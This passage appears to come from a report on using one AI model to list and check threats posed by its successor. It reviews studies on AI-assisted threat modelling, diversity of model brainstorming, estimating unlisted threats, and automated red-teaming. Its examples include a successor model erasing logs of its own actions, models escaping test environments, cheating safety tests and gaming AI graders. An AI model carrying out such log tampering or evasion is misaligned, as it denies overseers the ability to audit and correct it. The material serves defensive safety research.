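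A second checker would help if its errors were independent of the first checker's. At the original rates of 90% and 5%, it would cut the 542 entries to about 65, of which 40 would be real. Together, the two checks would miss ten of the 50 real threats. If the second checker makes the same errors as the first, it removes none of the false alarms, and the staff still have 542 entries to read.

Reading the reports takes time, and the reader's standards may drift. In September 2026 Tim Schipper judged eight entries in a contest on responding to AI incidents. The organisers estimated that each report would take 20 to 30 minutes, including written feedback. At that pace, 542 reports would take one person 180 to 270 hours. In *Eight reports, one bar*, Schipper (2026) found the estimate about right but worried that he would not judge the seventh report by the same standard as the first. A script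 he used to monitor his scoring showed that his standard had dropped by three quarters of a level. This evidence comes from one judge and eight reports, but even a small drop matters when nearly every entry is false. If the rate of wrongly passed entries rose from 5% to 10%, the number of false alarms would double to 995.

When people can test a threat by running the attack, the false-alarm rate can be close to zero. A machine can try 10,000 suspected software flaws and report only the attacks that worked, which leaves staff a short list to read. For other threats, staff can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before they accept a threat as real. But they will then also reject some real threats, most likely unfamiliar ones with little evidence behind them.

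### Debate and AI critique

AI systems could also help with the checking. In a debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do. One copy might argue that N+1 could erase the record of its actions, and the other that it couldn't. The debate makes checking easier if it brings out a fact the staff can test, such as whether N+1 has permission to change the logs. If it doesn't, the staff are relying on true arguments being more persuasive than false ones.

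Experiments with simple forms of this help have been disappointing. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked 192 people two-choice questions that were hard without specialist knowledge. Participants could discuss each question with GPT-4, which they knew was right most of the time (its accuracy on these questions was 75%). Half first read GPT-4's arguments for both answers. Reading these arguments did not improve accuracy overall, but it did improve accuracy on the questions GPT-4 had got wrong.

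On a list with 50 real threats among 10,000 entries, the assistant is nearly always wrong, so arguments for both sides may help more there than they did overall in the experiment. But the reviewers' bias would also be the opposite of that of the participants, who expected the model to be right. After rejecting 200 false alarms, reviewers will expect the next entry to be false as well. A good argument in favour of each entry might then keep them from rejecting some of the real threats.

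In a second experiment, people searched the web to check long answers from GPT-4, and half of them also had guidance from GPT-4 on how to check them. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. A reviewer's growing confidence is therefore poor evidence that a threat is real.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a more encouraging experiment from 2022, in which people working with a model had done better than either alone. Some of the gain probably came from people answering the questions they already knew the answers to and deferring to the model on the rest. This advantage shrinks as models learn more. Staff may keep it longer on facts about their own company, such as which old server still accepts a shared password, because N will not have read those anywhere.

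A review of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, summarised by Recchia and colleagues, found that teams of people and AI tended to gain on tasks that involved creating content and to lose on tasks that involved making decisions. Listing threats resembles creating content, while accepting or rejecting them resembles making decisions. The teams did better than either partner alone when the people were more capable than the AI, and usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more capable.

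Today's models are far more capable than GPT-4. They can probably write better critiques, but they can also defend a false claim better. A 2024 study gave judges a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time. Stronger advisers made the judges less accurate. Replacing the human judge with a model may not solve this. Mowshowitz describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not it is what the user wanted. If the staff reward N for every threat that an AI checker passes, N may produce threats that pass the check even if they are unrealistic.

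### What a confirmed threat leaves open

Even a perfect checker could only confirm or reject the threats on the list. One working example is enough to show that a threat exists, but to show that the list is complete, the staff would have to rule out everything they have not listed. This is possible for the factors of 8,051, because anyone can try every prime below 83 and find that none divides it. Nobody has a corresponding list of the strategies open to N+1. Researchers can estimate how many threats remain unlisted, for instance from how often separate brainstorming runs repeat one another, but they cannot check that estimate the way they can check a threat.

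A recent test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) shows that a model can miss weaknesses that more capable models find. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose design had been through threat modelling and a security review. The institute planted no way in, so the models had to find their own. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every test. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated technical problem stopped the last one, and GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, so the results do not show what the public versions would do. A company that had used GPT-5.6 Sol to look for ways into this network would have found none and might have concluded that none existed.

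## How good are language models at listing threats?

Staff who simply ask model N how model N+1 could cause serious harm will probably get a sensible but generic list. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 papers on language models in safety engineering. Simple prompts quickly produced useful candidate hazards, but researchers repeatedly reported that the lists included vague or duplicate entries and missed rare hazards. Newer tools often split the question into smaller ones.

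### Breaking the question up

The analysis starts with a description of the system. For N+1, the staff would list what it can read and change, which passwords it holds, and who checks its work. If they leave out an old server that N+1 can reach, N is unlikely to name a threat involving that server.

N then works through the description with a series of prompts, each about one kind of harm or one kind of attacker. STRIDE, a common set for software, has six categories: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (being able to deny an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one should not have). Under repudiation, N might write that N+1 could switch off the logs that record its actions. The staff could also prompt by actor, asking first what a malicious customer could do with N+1 and then what N+1 could do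 on its own. N or another model merges duplicates, criticises weak entries and ranks the rest by severity and likelihood, and then the list goes to experts.

*THREATFOREST* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does most of this from a program's source code. One AI agent reads the code and records the services, login methods and data flows it finds. A second agent writes threats in a fixed form that covers who attacks, what access they have, what they do and what harm follows. Ordinary software checks that each threat refers to a component in the description, and sends the work back if it does not.

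Another agent turns each threat into an attack tree, a diagram with the attacker's goal at the root and concrete actions at the tips. Suppose the goal is to erase the record of N+1's actions. N+1 would have to get permission to change the logs and then change them before anyone reads them. It could get permission by stealing an administrator's password or exploiting a flaw in the logging software. The staff can use the tree to see where one protection would block several routes. The system then matches the actions to catalogues of known attack techniques and suggests protections. Experts can correct the description, answer questions about how the company uses the program, and remove threats or point out missing ones.

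*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) argues that engineers who start from an AI's analysis spend most of their time checking it and find it harder to think of hazards outside its categories. The paper estimates that checking takes 60 to 70% of their effort, but this figure was not measured. The staff can avoid this risk by writing their own list before they read N's.

### Generating scenarios without seeing the earlier ones

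*Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar procedure to risks much closer to the staff's question, such as an AI deceiving its users, cheating on safety tests or manipulating its successor. An AI agent writes test scenarios in which a model could behave in these ways. The agent does not see any earlier scenarios, because a model that sees examples tends to produce small variations on them.

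A second agent then compares each draft with a bank of accepted scenarios. It also looks for plots that recur with different surface details, such as the monitoring happening to be offline. If a draft is too similar, the agent sends it back for revision and may suggest a line of work that the bank does not yet include. The system produced more than 1,000 scenarios this way.

People chose the system's seven risk categories and 20 subcategories in advance, from published research and known incidents. They also wrote two or three starting examples for each pairing of a risk with a type of scenario. One of the second agent's tests is whether a draft fits its assigned risk category, so a draft that revealed an eighth kind of risk would probably fail. Kumarage and colleagues do not claim that their categories are complete. They designed the system so that others can add more, but someone has to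 think of each new category first.

### Plausible threats and correct labels

Leo and colleagues tested their system on seven sample applications, including one for travel booking and one for analysing health data. It produced an average of 12 threats and 240 attack steps per application. A panel of language models scored the output against quality criteria, and another model could lower the scores but not raise them. Experts then reviewed the results. Threats, attack trees and protections scored between 0.63 and 0.68 out of 1. The matches to known attack techniques scored only 0.29, because the small model that made them was poor at matching.

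Leo and colleagues also gave the whole job to the same main model in a single prompt. The entries it produced were as good as the full system's or better, and its matches to known techniques scored 0.63, but the full system covered more. Splitting up the question therefore seems to make a list broader without making each entry better. The panel judged threats by whether they were clear and plausible for the application, and nobody attacked the applications to find out which threats were real.

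In *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026) tested a much narrower task with a definite answer key. They gave eight small language models descriptions of six known threats to 5G phone networks and asked which STRIDE categories applied to each. An answer was correct if it matched the labels in an earlier paper. They tried 52 configurations, varying the model, the prompt and how random the answers were.

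They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of correct labels a model found with the share of its labels that were correct, and lowered the score for unusable answers. The best configuration without randomness reached 68.75%. Of the 36 possible labels (six categories for each of six threats), it found 11 of the 14 correct ones and added seven wrong ones. That sounds respectable, but a program that ticked every box would score

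$$F_1=\frac{2\times 14}{2\times 14+22}=56\%$$

Only three of the 26 configurations without randomness did better than this. Larger models usually scored higher, but those with three billion parameters averaged 36%, compared with 39% for those with one billion. Extra training on telecommunications or security texts did not reliably help either. Pourhanifeh and colleagues conclude that the gains from scale are neither consistent nor sufficient for reliable threat modelling. The largest models they tested had only eight billion parameters, so the study is weak evidence about the best current systems. It also tested whether models could sort threats that people had already found, and a model could do that well but still fail to think of any threats itself.

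### Comparisons with safety engineers

Engineers have long listed hazards in factories, cars and aircraft, so researchers can compare a model's list with an expert's. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through a plant section by section and uses guide words such as "more", "less" and "no" to ask what would happen if, say, the flow through a pipe changed.

In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave four models, including GPT-4o, the same diagram of pipes and instruments. All four produced worksheets that closely resembled an expert's, with F1 scores above 86%, but only 19 to 37% of the scenarios in them were valid. The models were much better at imitating a HAZOP worksheet than at finding hazards. If the staff judged N's list by its resemblance to earlier threat lists, they could accept a list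 whose threats are mostly invalid.

Newer models still have trouble with details. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, on real cases from the car industry. All the cases involved the same fault, in which a car accelerates or drives off when it should not, but the road, weather, speeds and people nearby varied. The models had to explain what could happen and who was in danger, and another language model compared their answers with those of certified safety engineers. With a few worked examples in the prompt, every model scored above 0.95 out of 1 for naming the people at risk. None scored above 0.20 for the chain of events that led to the danger. The models often left out the details that made the situation dangerous.

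The models were also poor at ranking. When they had to assign each case to a risk class, the best F1 score, averaged over the classes, was 0.261. When asked to write out their reasoning first, they classified 41.0% of the cases that needed special safety measures as needing none, up from 14.9% without that request. If N ranks 200 threats and the staff read only the top 20, errors like this could cause them to miss a serious threat that N had already found.

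Another method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), looks for accidents that can happen even when every part works as designed. Engineers draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of a system. For every action a controller can take, they ask whether harm could follow if the controller takes it, fails to take it, takes it at the wrong time, or stops it too soon or too late. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, used ChatGPT to apply STPA to an emergency brake and an electricity system. They judged ChatGPT inadequate without human help but thought that, in a carefully designed process, it might outperform experts. Siddique cites a later study in which an expert had to correct about half of the unsafe actions that ChatGPT-4 listed.

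STPA suits AI assistance because software can enforce its thoroughness. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, action and type of error. The model must fill each slot or explain why it does not apply, so it cannot skip one. But the model also writes the list of controllers and actions, so the tool creates no slots for anything the model leaves off that list.

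Tetteh and colleagues had the tool analyse its own design, then searched its output for 29 safety principles they had already written down. A pair of models that included Claude Opus 4.8 recovered 26 of them, while a weaker pair recovered 15. This is some evidence that better models recall more of a fixed list, although a principle counted as recovered whenever the text contained matching words. The result may also be fragile, because an earlier apparent jump to full coverage of some principles disappeared when they repeated the experiment under controlled conditions.

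Experts can still do better than language models when researchers compare whole lists. The German research institute Fraunhofer IKS tested a structured assistant that looks up relevant documents, using a small case of people and machines working together in manufacturing. The assistant's hazards were better than an ordinary language model's, and it took less expert effort than a workshop, but its list was less complete than the experts' own.

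### What a known list cannot reward

Most of these comparisons measure recall, the share of an existing human-written list that the model also names, but the staff want the model to cover the strategies actually open to N+1.

Recall and coverage can rank two assistants in opposite orders. Suppose 40 strategies are open to N+1 and experts know 25 of them. One assistant names 20 of the known strategies and no others, while another names 15 of the known ones and 12 of the 15 that experts had missed. The first has higher recall, the share of known strategies named (80% against 60%), but the second has higher coverage, the share of all 40 (67.5% against 50%). An F1 score is even more misleading than recall because it counts the 12 new strategies as false alarms, giving the first assistant 89% and the second 58%.

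The choice of reference list also affects which gaps a study finds. An early study, *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2024), drew its reference list from the news. The researchers collected 91,930 articles about AI from 266 outlets and had GPT-3.5 extract descriptions of AI systems and the harms they reported. They trained GPT-3 and a small open model, Mistral-7B, on these pairs. They then gave descriptions of other AI systems to the trained models and to two models without this training, including GPT-4, and asked what harms those systems could cause. The trained Mistral-7B's answers were about as good as GPT-4's and covered some categories of harm that GPT-4 missed.

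GPT-4's gaps are hard to interpret because the prompt asked for only one harm per system, in one sentence. The answers show which harms it named first, and a longer list might have included the missing ones. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024), in *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies*, note that alienation and loss of agency appear in research on AI harms but were missing from both their news categories and the trained models' answers. They also asked the models about the harms of their own method. GPT-4 suggested that the method could erode public trust in government, which they had not considered. This result is small, but it is closer to what the staff want than a high score on a list of known harms.

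Some systems build a preference for known events into their definition of a plausible threat. Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues (2026), in *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems*, generate scenarios from reports that pilots and other aviation workers send to NASA. They call a scenario novel if it combines known factors in a new way, and do not require a previously unknown kind of failure. One version of their system searches for combinations of causes with a high plausibility score. For a scenario x with p causes, the score is

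$$\pi(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{p}\frac{\delta_k(x)}{\binom{p}{k}}$$

where δₖ is the number of groups of k causes that have already occurred together with the same outcome. Suppose ice and a failed flight computer have each preceded an emergency landing, but never the same one. Both single causes have a precedent and the pair has none, so the score is 2/2 + 0/1 = 1, out of a possible 2. A scenario made up entirely of new causes scores zero. The software flaw through which OpenAI's models left their test environment had no precedent in this sense, because nobody knew it existed.

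Mascia and colleagues then judge how realistic a scenario is by its similarity to the closest real report they set aside for testing. They acknowledge that a realistic event would score badly if it were unlike any of these reports.

A model that can only recall known threats is still useful. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) argue in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* that developers of products with machine learning seldom carry out a hazard analysis, because it takes time and expertise, and that an analysis would reveal many problems that seem unforeseeable. If they are right, an assistant with no original ideas could prevent a good deal of harm by reducing the time and expertise the analysis takes, though it would help less against N+1's most unusual strategies.

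### Asking an old model about later events

To test whether a model can identify new threats, researchers could take one whose training data ends in June 2025, describe coding agents as people knew them then, and ask how such agents could cause harm. They would then compare its list with the incidents of 2026. They would exclude any incident that experts had predicted in print before the cutoff, because the model might be recalling those predictions.

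They would also need to decide in advance how specific a match must be. "An agent leaves its test environment" fits several incidents of 2026, but people had worried about that for years. It would be much more impressive if the model had predicted that testers would tell an agent it was offline while a configuration mistake connected it to the internet. The judges should not know which lists came from the model and which from people who had the same information. An entry that matches no incident may be a real threat that has not happened yet, so the test could count correct predictions but not false alarms.

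It is hard to find a model that knows nothing of the later events. *LLMLagBench* (2025) reports that the end of a model's training data often differs considerably from its release date, and that many models have several partial cutoffs from different stages of training. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a paper on mistakes in security research with language models, recommends testing only on data from after the cutoff. If the data spans the cutoff, researchers can check whether performance drops on the later part, though a drop may only mean that the model had memorised the earlier part.

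Models trained only on old texts more cleanly separate what a model has read from what happened later. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) uses talkie-1930, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English texts from before 1930, to study whether people can predict its moral judgements. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) concerns another such model. Researchers could ask these models what might go wrong with the machines and medicines of their day. But they are much weaker than current assistants, so a poor result would not show that current assistants would also fail.

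Nobody appears to have published a test like this for threat lists, although a few studies include parts of it. *Revisiting Vulnerability Patch Localization* (2025) tested a method based on GPT-4o-mini, whose training data ended in October 2023, on 25 software flaws disclosed in 2024. The method still worked well, but the task was to find the code change that had fixed a known flaw. *RECALL-MM* (2025) compares a model's predictions with the reasons for real product recalls rather than with experts' expectations. The model scored 0.93 for choking but only 0.32 for poisoning, a hazard that is harder to see in a description of how a product looks. However, the model chose from a fixed list of hazards, and its training data may have included information about the recalls.

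*Beyond Reactive Safety* (2025) describes a test in which a model had to advise Volkswagen before the company cheated on emissions tests. The prompt left out the date and names to hide the outcome. The model's first answer missed the danger and would have allowed the same mistake. After a simulation of the likely consequences, its answer included a warning about legal and reputational damage. This improvement is weak evidence of foresight, because the model may still have drawn on what it had learned about the scandal in training. The first answer shows that a model can fail to warn about a danger even when its training data probably described it at length.

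A test that relies on an old training cutoff would always measure an old assistant. But the staff would want to use the newest one, and the incidents that could test it have not happened yet.

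## Do more AI brainstorming runs cover more threats?

The staff could ask model N for a threat list a thousand times and merge the answers. The more the answers differ, the more threats the merged list will cover. Homogenization is the tendency of ideas produced with language models to resemble one another across runs, users and models. If this tendency is strong, the thousandth list will contain few threats that are missing from the first ten.

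Homogenization does more harm in threat analysis than in most creative work. A company looking for a new product needs only one very good idea, so it loses little by missing another that is just as good. For the staff, finding one strategy doesn't make up for missing another. If N lists 39 of the 40 strategies open to N+1, and N+1 uses the fortieth, protections against the other 39 may do nothing to stop it.

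### One favourite answer and a long tail

Concern about homogenization goes back at least to 2024, when Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser studied people who wrote short stories with help from a language model. The individual stories were better, but they were also more like one another. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, found the same trade-off when GPT-4 and university students proposed new products.

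Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) looked for the effect on a much larger scale in *Artificial Hivemind*. They gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each, and used software to score how similar in meaning any two answers were, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82, and two versions of the Qwen model wrote the same motto word for word. In the paper's best-known example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time. Jiang and colleagues reported two main groups of answers, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver.

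Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute much of this in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, a re-examination published in September 2026. They collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models and had Claude Fable 5 label what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers. They found no second large group, only a long tail of 36 other comparisons, including pickpockets, glaciers and candles. A weaver appeared in 13.6%. (The shares add up to more than 100% because some answers offered several metaphors.) In answers that Jiang and colleagues had collected from 43 models, the river's share was 90.2% and weaving's was 3.3%.

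Schaeffer and colleagues also question the similarity scores. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a style, so they score fairly high even when their ideas differ. Among pairs that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, 20 to 32% scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often. So the answers still converge to some extent, but less than the original comparison suggested.

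The preference for one answer also persists, though people may share it. The river is among the oldest human metaphors for time, and neither paper measures how often people would choose it. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but suspected that language models had written most of them.

A long tail is better for the staff than two tight groups would have been, because the rare ideas already turn up under an ordinary prompt and N only has to produce them more often. Much of the tail came from answers that offered more than one metaphor, and 26 of the 37 comparisons appeared only in such answers. Asking N for 20 threats at a time should therefore uncover more of the unusual ones than asking for its single best suggestion.

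*A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) compared 99 people with 99 separate sessions of GPT-4o, each asked for ten fitness product ideas. The researchers sorted every idea by the kind of fitness it served, the psychological need it met and the form of the product, so differences in wording did not count. The people's ideas covered 208 combinations of these categories, and the model's covered 89. Similarity scores like those in *Artificial Hivemind* made the gap look two to three times as large as this count did.

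Better models may not close this gap. In groups of ten, people's first ideas covered an average of 14.3 categories, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o and 4.2 for the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol. Terwiesch and colleagues found that most later models gave more varied product ideas than the GPT-4 of March 2023, but the newest model they tested dates from February 2025. The staff should therefore measure how varied N's lists are, because its scores on other tests are weak evidence of variety.

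### Different models, the same omissions

Listing a research paper's weaknesses is more like listing threats than writing a metaphor is, because the reviewer has to notice what could be wrong and has no answer key to check whether the list is complete. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compares four models from Google and OpenAI with seven biomedical experts. The models and experts assessed 24 papers on whether a virus similar to one that causes tumours in mice causes breast cancer in people. Three experts read each paper.

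When asked for a paper's limitations, the experts generally named different but compatible ones, while the models named similar ones. On questions about method, the models also tended to leave out the same things, such as whether the sample was large enough and which country the study came from. They were less likely than the experts to mention possible errors or missing information.

The models were still useful reviewers. A typical answer combined points from several experts, and the models sometimes raised an important limitation that all three experts had missed. In 64 to 68 of the 75 written answers that the researchers examined, a model left out something an expert had said. In 51 to 62, it added something correct that no expert had said. This suggests that one model could add a lot to a panel of experts, but a second would add much less.

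The comparison has its own weaknesses. Overlap between the answers was scored by GPT-5, which was also one of the four models. The models' answers were also thorough, and two thorough answers will share more than two selective ones. However, thoroughness cannot explain why the models left out the same things.

When the researchers gave the models less text, the models found some of the contradictions they had missed. Given a whole paper, no model found more than one of the 13 contradictions that a human reviewer had identified. Three of the models found between 9 and 12 when given only the passages that contained them, though all the models missed one contradiction even in the short passages. The staff do not know in advance which part of N+1's environment contains a threat, but they could give N the description of that environment one component at a time.

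### What extra runs find

Suppose each threat i has a probability pᵢ of appearing in any one run, and the runs are independent. The expected number of different threats after n runs is

$$E(n)=\sum_i \left[1-(1-p_i)^n\right]$$

Dividing this by the number of strategies open to N+1 gives the expected coverage, as long as the sum includes only real threats.

The simplest case, which *The Statistical Compass* (2026) sets out, has K equally likely types and one draw at a time, so every p is 1/K. With 41 equally likely threats, a given threat has a 95% chance of appearing within about 122 runs. But the metaphors about time were nothing like equally likely. Suppose instead that N names one threat per run, that it names the same obvious one 80% of the time, and that 40 others have a 0.5% chance each. A given rare threat then needs about 598 runs:

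$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-0.005)}\approx 598$$

The two cases have the same number of threats, but the expected results differ greatly.

| Runs | Threats found if all 41 are equally likely | Threats found if one takes 80% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 29 | 10 |
| 100 | 38 | 17 |
| 300 | 41 | 32 |
| 600 | 41 | 39 |

Even after 600 runs, the staff should expect to be missing two of the 40 rare threats. They would need roughly 1,330 runs for a 95% chance of finding all 40.

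If N+1 has ten more strategies that N would never name, coverage cannot rise above 41 out of 51, or 80%, no matter how many runs the staff make. The staff cannot tell whether those ten exist from seeing 200 lists in a row without a new entry.

Terwiesch and colleagues found a similar pattern when they generated more product ideas with GPT-4o. They measured the distance from each of 200 student ideas to the model's closest idea. As the model's pool grew from 100 ideas to 1,000, the average distance fell from 0.546 to 0.478 and showed no sign of levelling off. The distance for the student idea furthest from any of the model's ideas fell more slowly, from 0.762 to 0.711.

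### Estimating what is still missing

Ecologists face a similar problem when they count fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many of the next catch carry a mark. The staff can treat two threat lists as two catches. Suppose each list contains 40 real threats and they share 32. The second list has found 80% of the threats on the first. If it has also found 80% of all threats, then its 40 entries are 80% of the total:

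$$\hat N=\frac{40\times 40}{32}=50$$

The two lists contain 48 different threats between them, so only two seem to be missing.

This method is called capture–recapture. Its basic form assumes that the lists are independent and that every item is equally likely to appear on a list, as *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) explains in a study of deaths in Gaza. Threat lists from language models are likely to violate both assumptions.

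Suppose that 100 threats exist, and that N always names the 32 obvious ones and adds eight of the other 68 at random. Two lists made independently this way will share exactly 32 entries about 35% of the time. The staff would then estimate that 50 threats exist and that they have found 96% of them, when they have found 48% of the actual 100. If N is also unable to name some of the 68, the estimate will be further off. The formula always treats overlap as a sign that the lists cover nearly every threat, but lists can also overlap because N thinks of the same threats first.

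The formula can also overestimate the number of missing threats. If the staff ask one run about password theft and another about log tampering, the lists will hardly overlap, and the estimate will be enormous. The formula is therefore of little use when the staff have deliberately given the runs different topics.

With three or more lists, statisticians can allow for some pairs of lists being related. The staff could combine a list from N, one from their own specialists and one from incident reports. The usual models must still assume that no joint effect links all the lists at once. Threats that are hard for everyone to imagine would break that assumption, and they are the kind the staff most want to count.

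Another estimate uses the threats that N rarely lists. If f₁ threats appear exactly once across all runs and f₂ appear exactly twice, a formula by the statistician Anne Chao estimates that at least about f₁²/(2f₂) threats remain unseen. Suppose that in 30 runs of 20 entries each, 12 threats appear once and six appear twice. Then there are probably at least 12 more threats that no run has listed. A related method, Good–Turing estimation, which *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies to gaps in machine-learning data, estimates the chance that the next entry will be new. Here that chance is the 12 threats that appeared once divided by the 600 total entries, or 2%.

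These figures can help the staff decide when to stop repeating a prompt, but they don't account for threats that the prompt could never produce. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which uses Chao's method on samples from language models, states that the estimate covers only what a particular sampling process has not yet drawn, and that another process might draw something else.

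### Changing where the model starts

Repeating a prompt increases n without changing any p, but a different prompt can raise p. Suppose N never names a certain threat, however many times it is asked directly, but names it in 10% of runs when asked to think like the person who maintains the company's backups. With the second prompt, N has a 96% chance of naming the threat at least once in 30 runs.

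Terwiesch and colleagues scored several ways of doing this as 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of ideas, so a higher score means more varied ideas. All the machine results below come from GPT-4o, except those from the mixture of four models.

| Source of 100 product ideas | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.773 |
| Four models from different companies, mixed | 0.763 |
| Random personas, such as a nursing student on night shifts | 0.757 |
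| Problems chosen by people, solutions by the model | 0.739 |
| Random constraints, such as folding flat into an envelope | 0.735 |
| Short drafts that the model revises to be more different | 0.698 |
| A random Shakespeare sonnet in the prompt | 0.686 |
| Ordinary prompt | 0.679 |
| Each idea made "bolder" twice | 0.575 |
| A separate session for every idea | 0.452 |

Using a separate session for every idea might seem the most independent method, but it produced the worst result, because GPT-4o started afresh each time and kept giving the same answers. Asking for bolder ideas also made the ideas more alike, since many of the revised products acquired the same features, particularly scents. Adding irrelevant randomness, in the form of a sonnet, had almost no effect.

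Deng and colleagues attribute such results to two separate causes. First, people start from different places because each knows different things, while every session of a model draws on the same pooled knowledge. Second, early ideas limit later ones within a session, for both people and models. Personas address the first cause. Using 99 ordinary personas, such as a retired politician or an award-winning ink chemist, raised GPT-4o's total from 89 combinations to 208, the same as for people. Personas of famous fitness entrepreneurs produced only 164, perhaps because the model associates them with similar ideas.

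Personas made the second problem worse because each session kept to its character's concerns. Deng and colleagues therefore also asked the model to write ten short titles, revise them to be more distinct, and only then describe the products. In groups of 83, personas and these steps together produced 240 combinations of categories, compared with 196 for people working normally. People who followed the same revision steps did no better than usual. The methods ranked in the same order with two newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol.

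Kumarage and colleagues hid earlier scenarios from the generator, but doing so only stops early ideas from limiting later ones. The different starting points came from their risk categories.

The model can also propose the starting points. In *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026) had three models write slogans, short stories and unusual uses for everyday objects. As a baseline, they measured how evenly 150 independent answers spread across groups with similar meanings. When they told the models to stand out from other likely answers, about 18 answers matched that spread. When the model first planned five broad directions and then worked within each, with the same instruction, 7.4 answers were enough. For GPT-5.4, generating a full set of 150 answers this way took about 1.6 times as much computation as the baseline. Showing the model several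 earlier answers and asking it to differ from them worked about equally well but took 3.7 times as much.

Planned directions seem to work best for a developer with many runs to spread out. But the same model produces both the plan and the answers, so if N does not list attacks through the backup system as a direction, none of its runs will start there. Staff can add their own directions, and they could base personas on the jobs that bring people into contact with N+1, such as auditors and cleaners with access to the server room.

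Changing the prompt may change the wording of a model's answers but little else. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five reworded prompts, including one that asked the model to avoid clichés. The best more than tripled one measure of variety among the answers, but the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, and that increase could have been due to chance. The most common idea did make up a smaller share of the answers they could classify. In *IDEAFix* (2026), Carichon, Sharma and colleagues likewise report that simple prompts made ideas more original, but the outputs of different models remained alike.

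Mixing models is easy, but the gain may be small. The mixture of four models in the table scored 0.763, while the best of the four scored 0.756 alone. Mixing may still protect the staff against choosing an unusually repetitive model. OpenAI's o3-mini, which was not in the mixture, scored 0.495 because it kept proposing desk organisers. If several models share the same omissions, as in the study of research papers, mixing them will not correct those omissions.

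Human-led brainstorming preserves the existing variety in people's ideas. *Partnering with Generative AI* (Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel, 2026) reports an experiment in which 486 people looked for new uses for car sensors. When the model rewrote participants' ideas, the ideas got better but more alike. When it asked questions or made suggestions and left the writing to the participants, the ideas also improved and stayed as varied as before. A second experiment, with 640 people working on product ideas, supported these findings. A member of the safety staff could therefore write down a threat first, then have N ask who else could carry it out or what would happen if the logs were unavailable.

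None of these experiments measured whether a more varied list contains more real threats. Adding nonsense also makes a list more varied, and the staff have to check every new entry. In the product study, the student ideas least like anything GPT-4 had proposed were weaker on average, as customers were less willing to buy them. That is a reason for a company to ignore such products, but not for the staff to ignore unusual attacks, which can work even if they sound unappealing.

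The human scores also come from large groups of people who worked separately. A safety team of five specialists who trained in the same field and read the same incident reports may be much less varied than 99 strangers, so AI runs from many different starting points could add more for that team than the comparisons with people suggest.

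## What can automated search find that nobody listed?

Even with a varied threat list, the staff can only guess which entries N+1 would act on. Once N+1 exists, an automated adversarial search can test it directly. Suppose N sets a programming task in which a customer's files contain a password. A scorer, usually another language model, rates how harmful N+1's actions are from 0 to 10. If N+1 ignores the password, N might make the task harder to finish without it. If the score then rises to 4, N keeps that change and repeats the process.

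N can build on any change that raises the score, even if it can't explain why the change works, so the search can reach a failure nobody had thought of. The search works best when the score rises in steps. If N+1 scores 0 on every task until four unusual conditions coincide, the earlier results give N nothing to build on, and the search does no better than trying tasks at random.

### From offensive replies to a grid of tests

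*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, a 2022 paper from Google DeepMind, describes an early version of this loop. Ethan Perez and colleagues had one language model write questions for a chatbot and used a second program to pick out the offensive replies, which numbered in the tens of thousands. They also trained the question writer on its successes, but strong rewards for success made its questions repetitive.

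Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, built a tool that helped people find text describing injuries that a filter had let through. Finding a failure with the tool took 13 minutes. After the researchers trained the filter on these failures, people could still find failures, but it took them 26 minutes.

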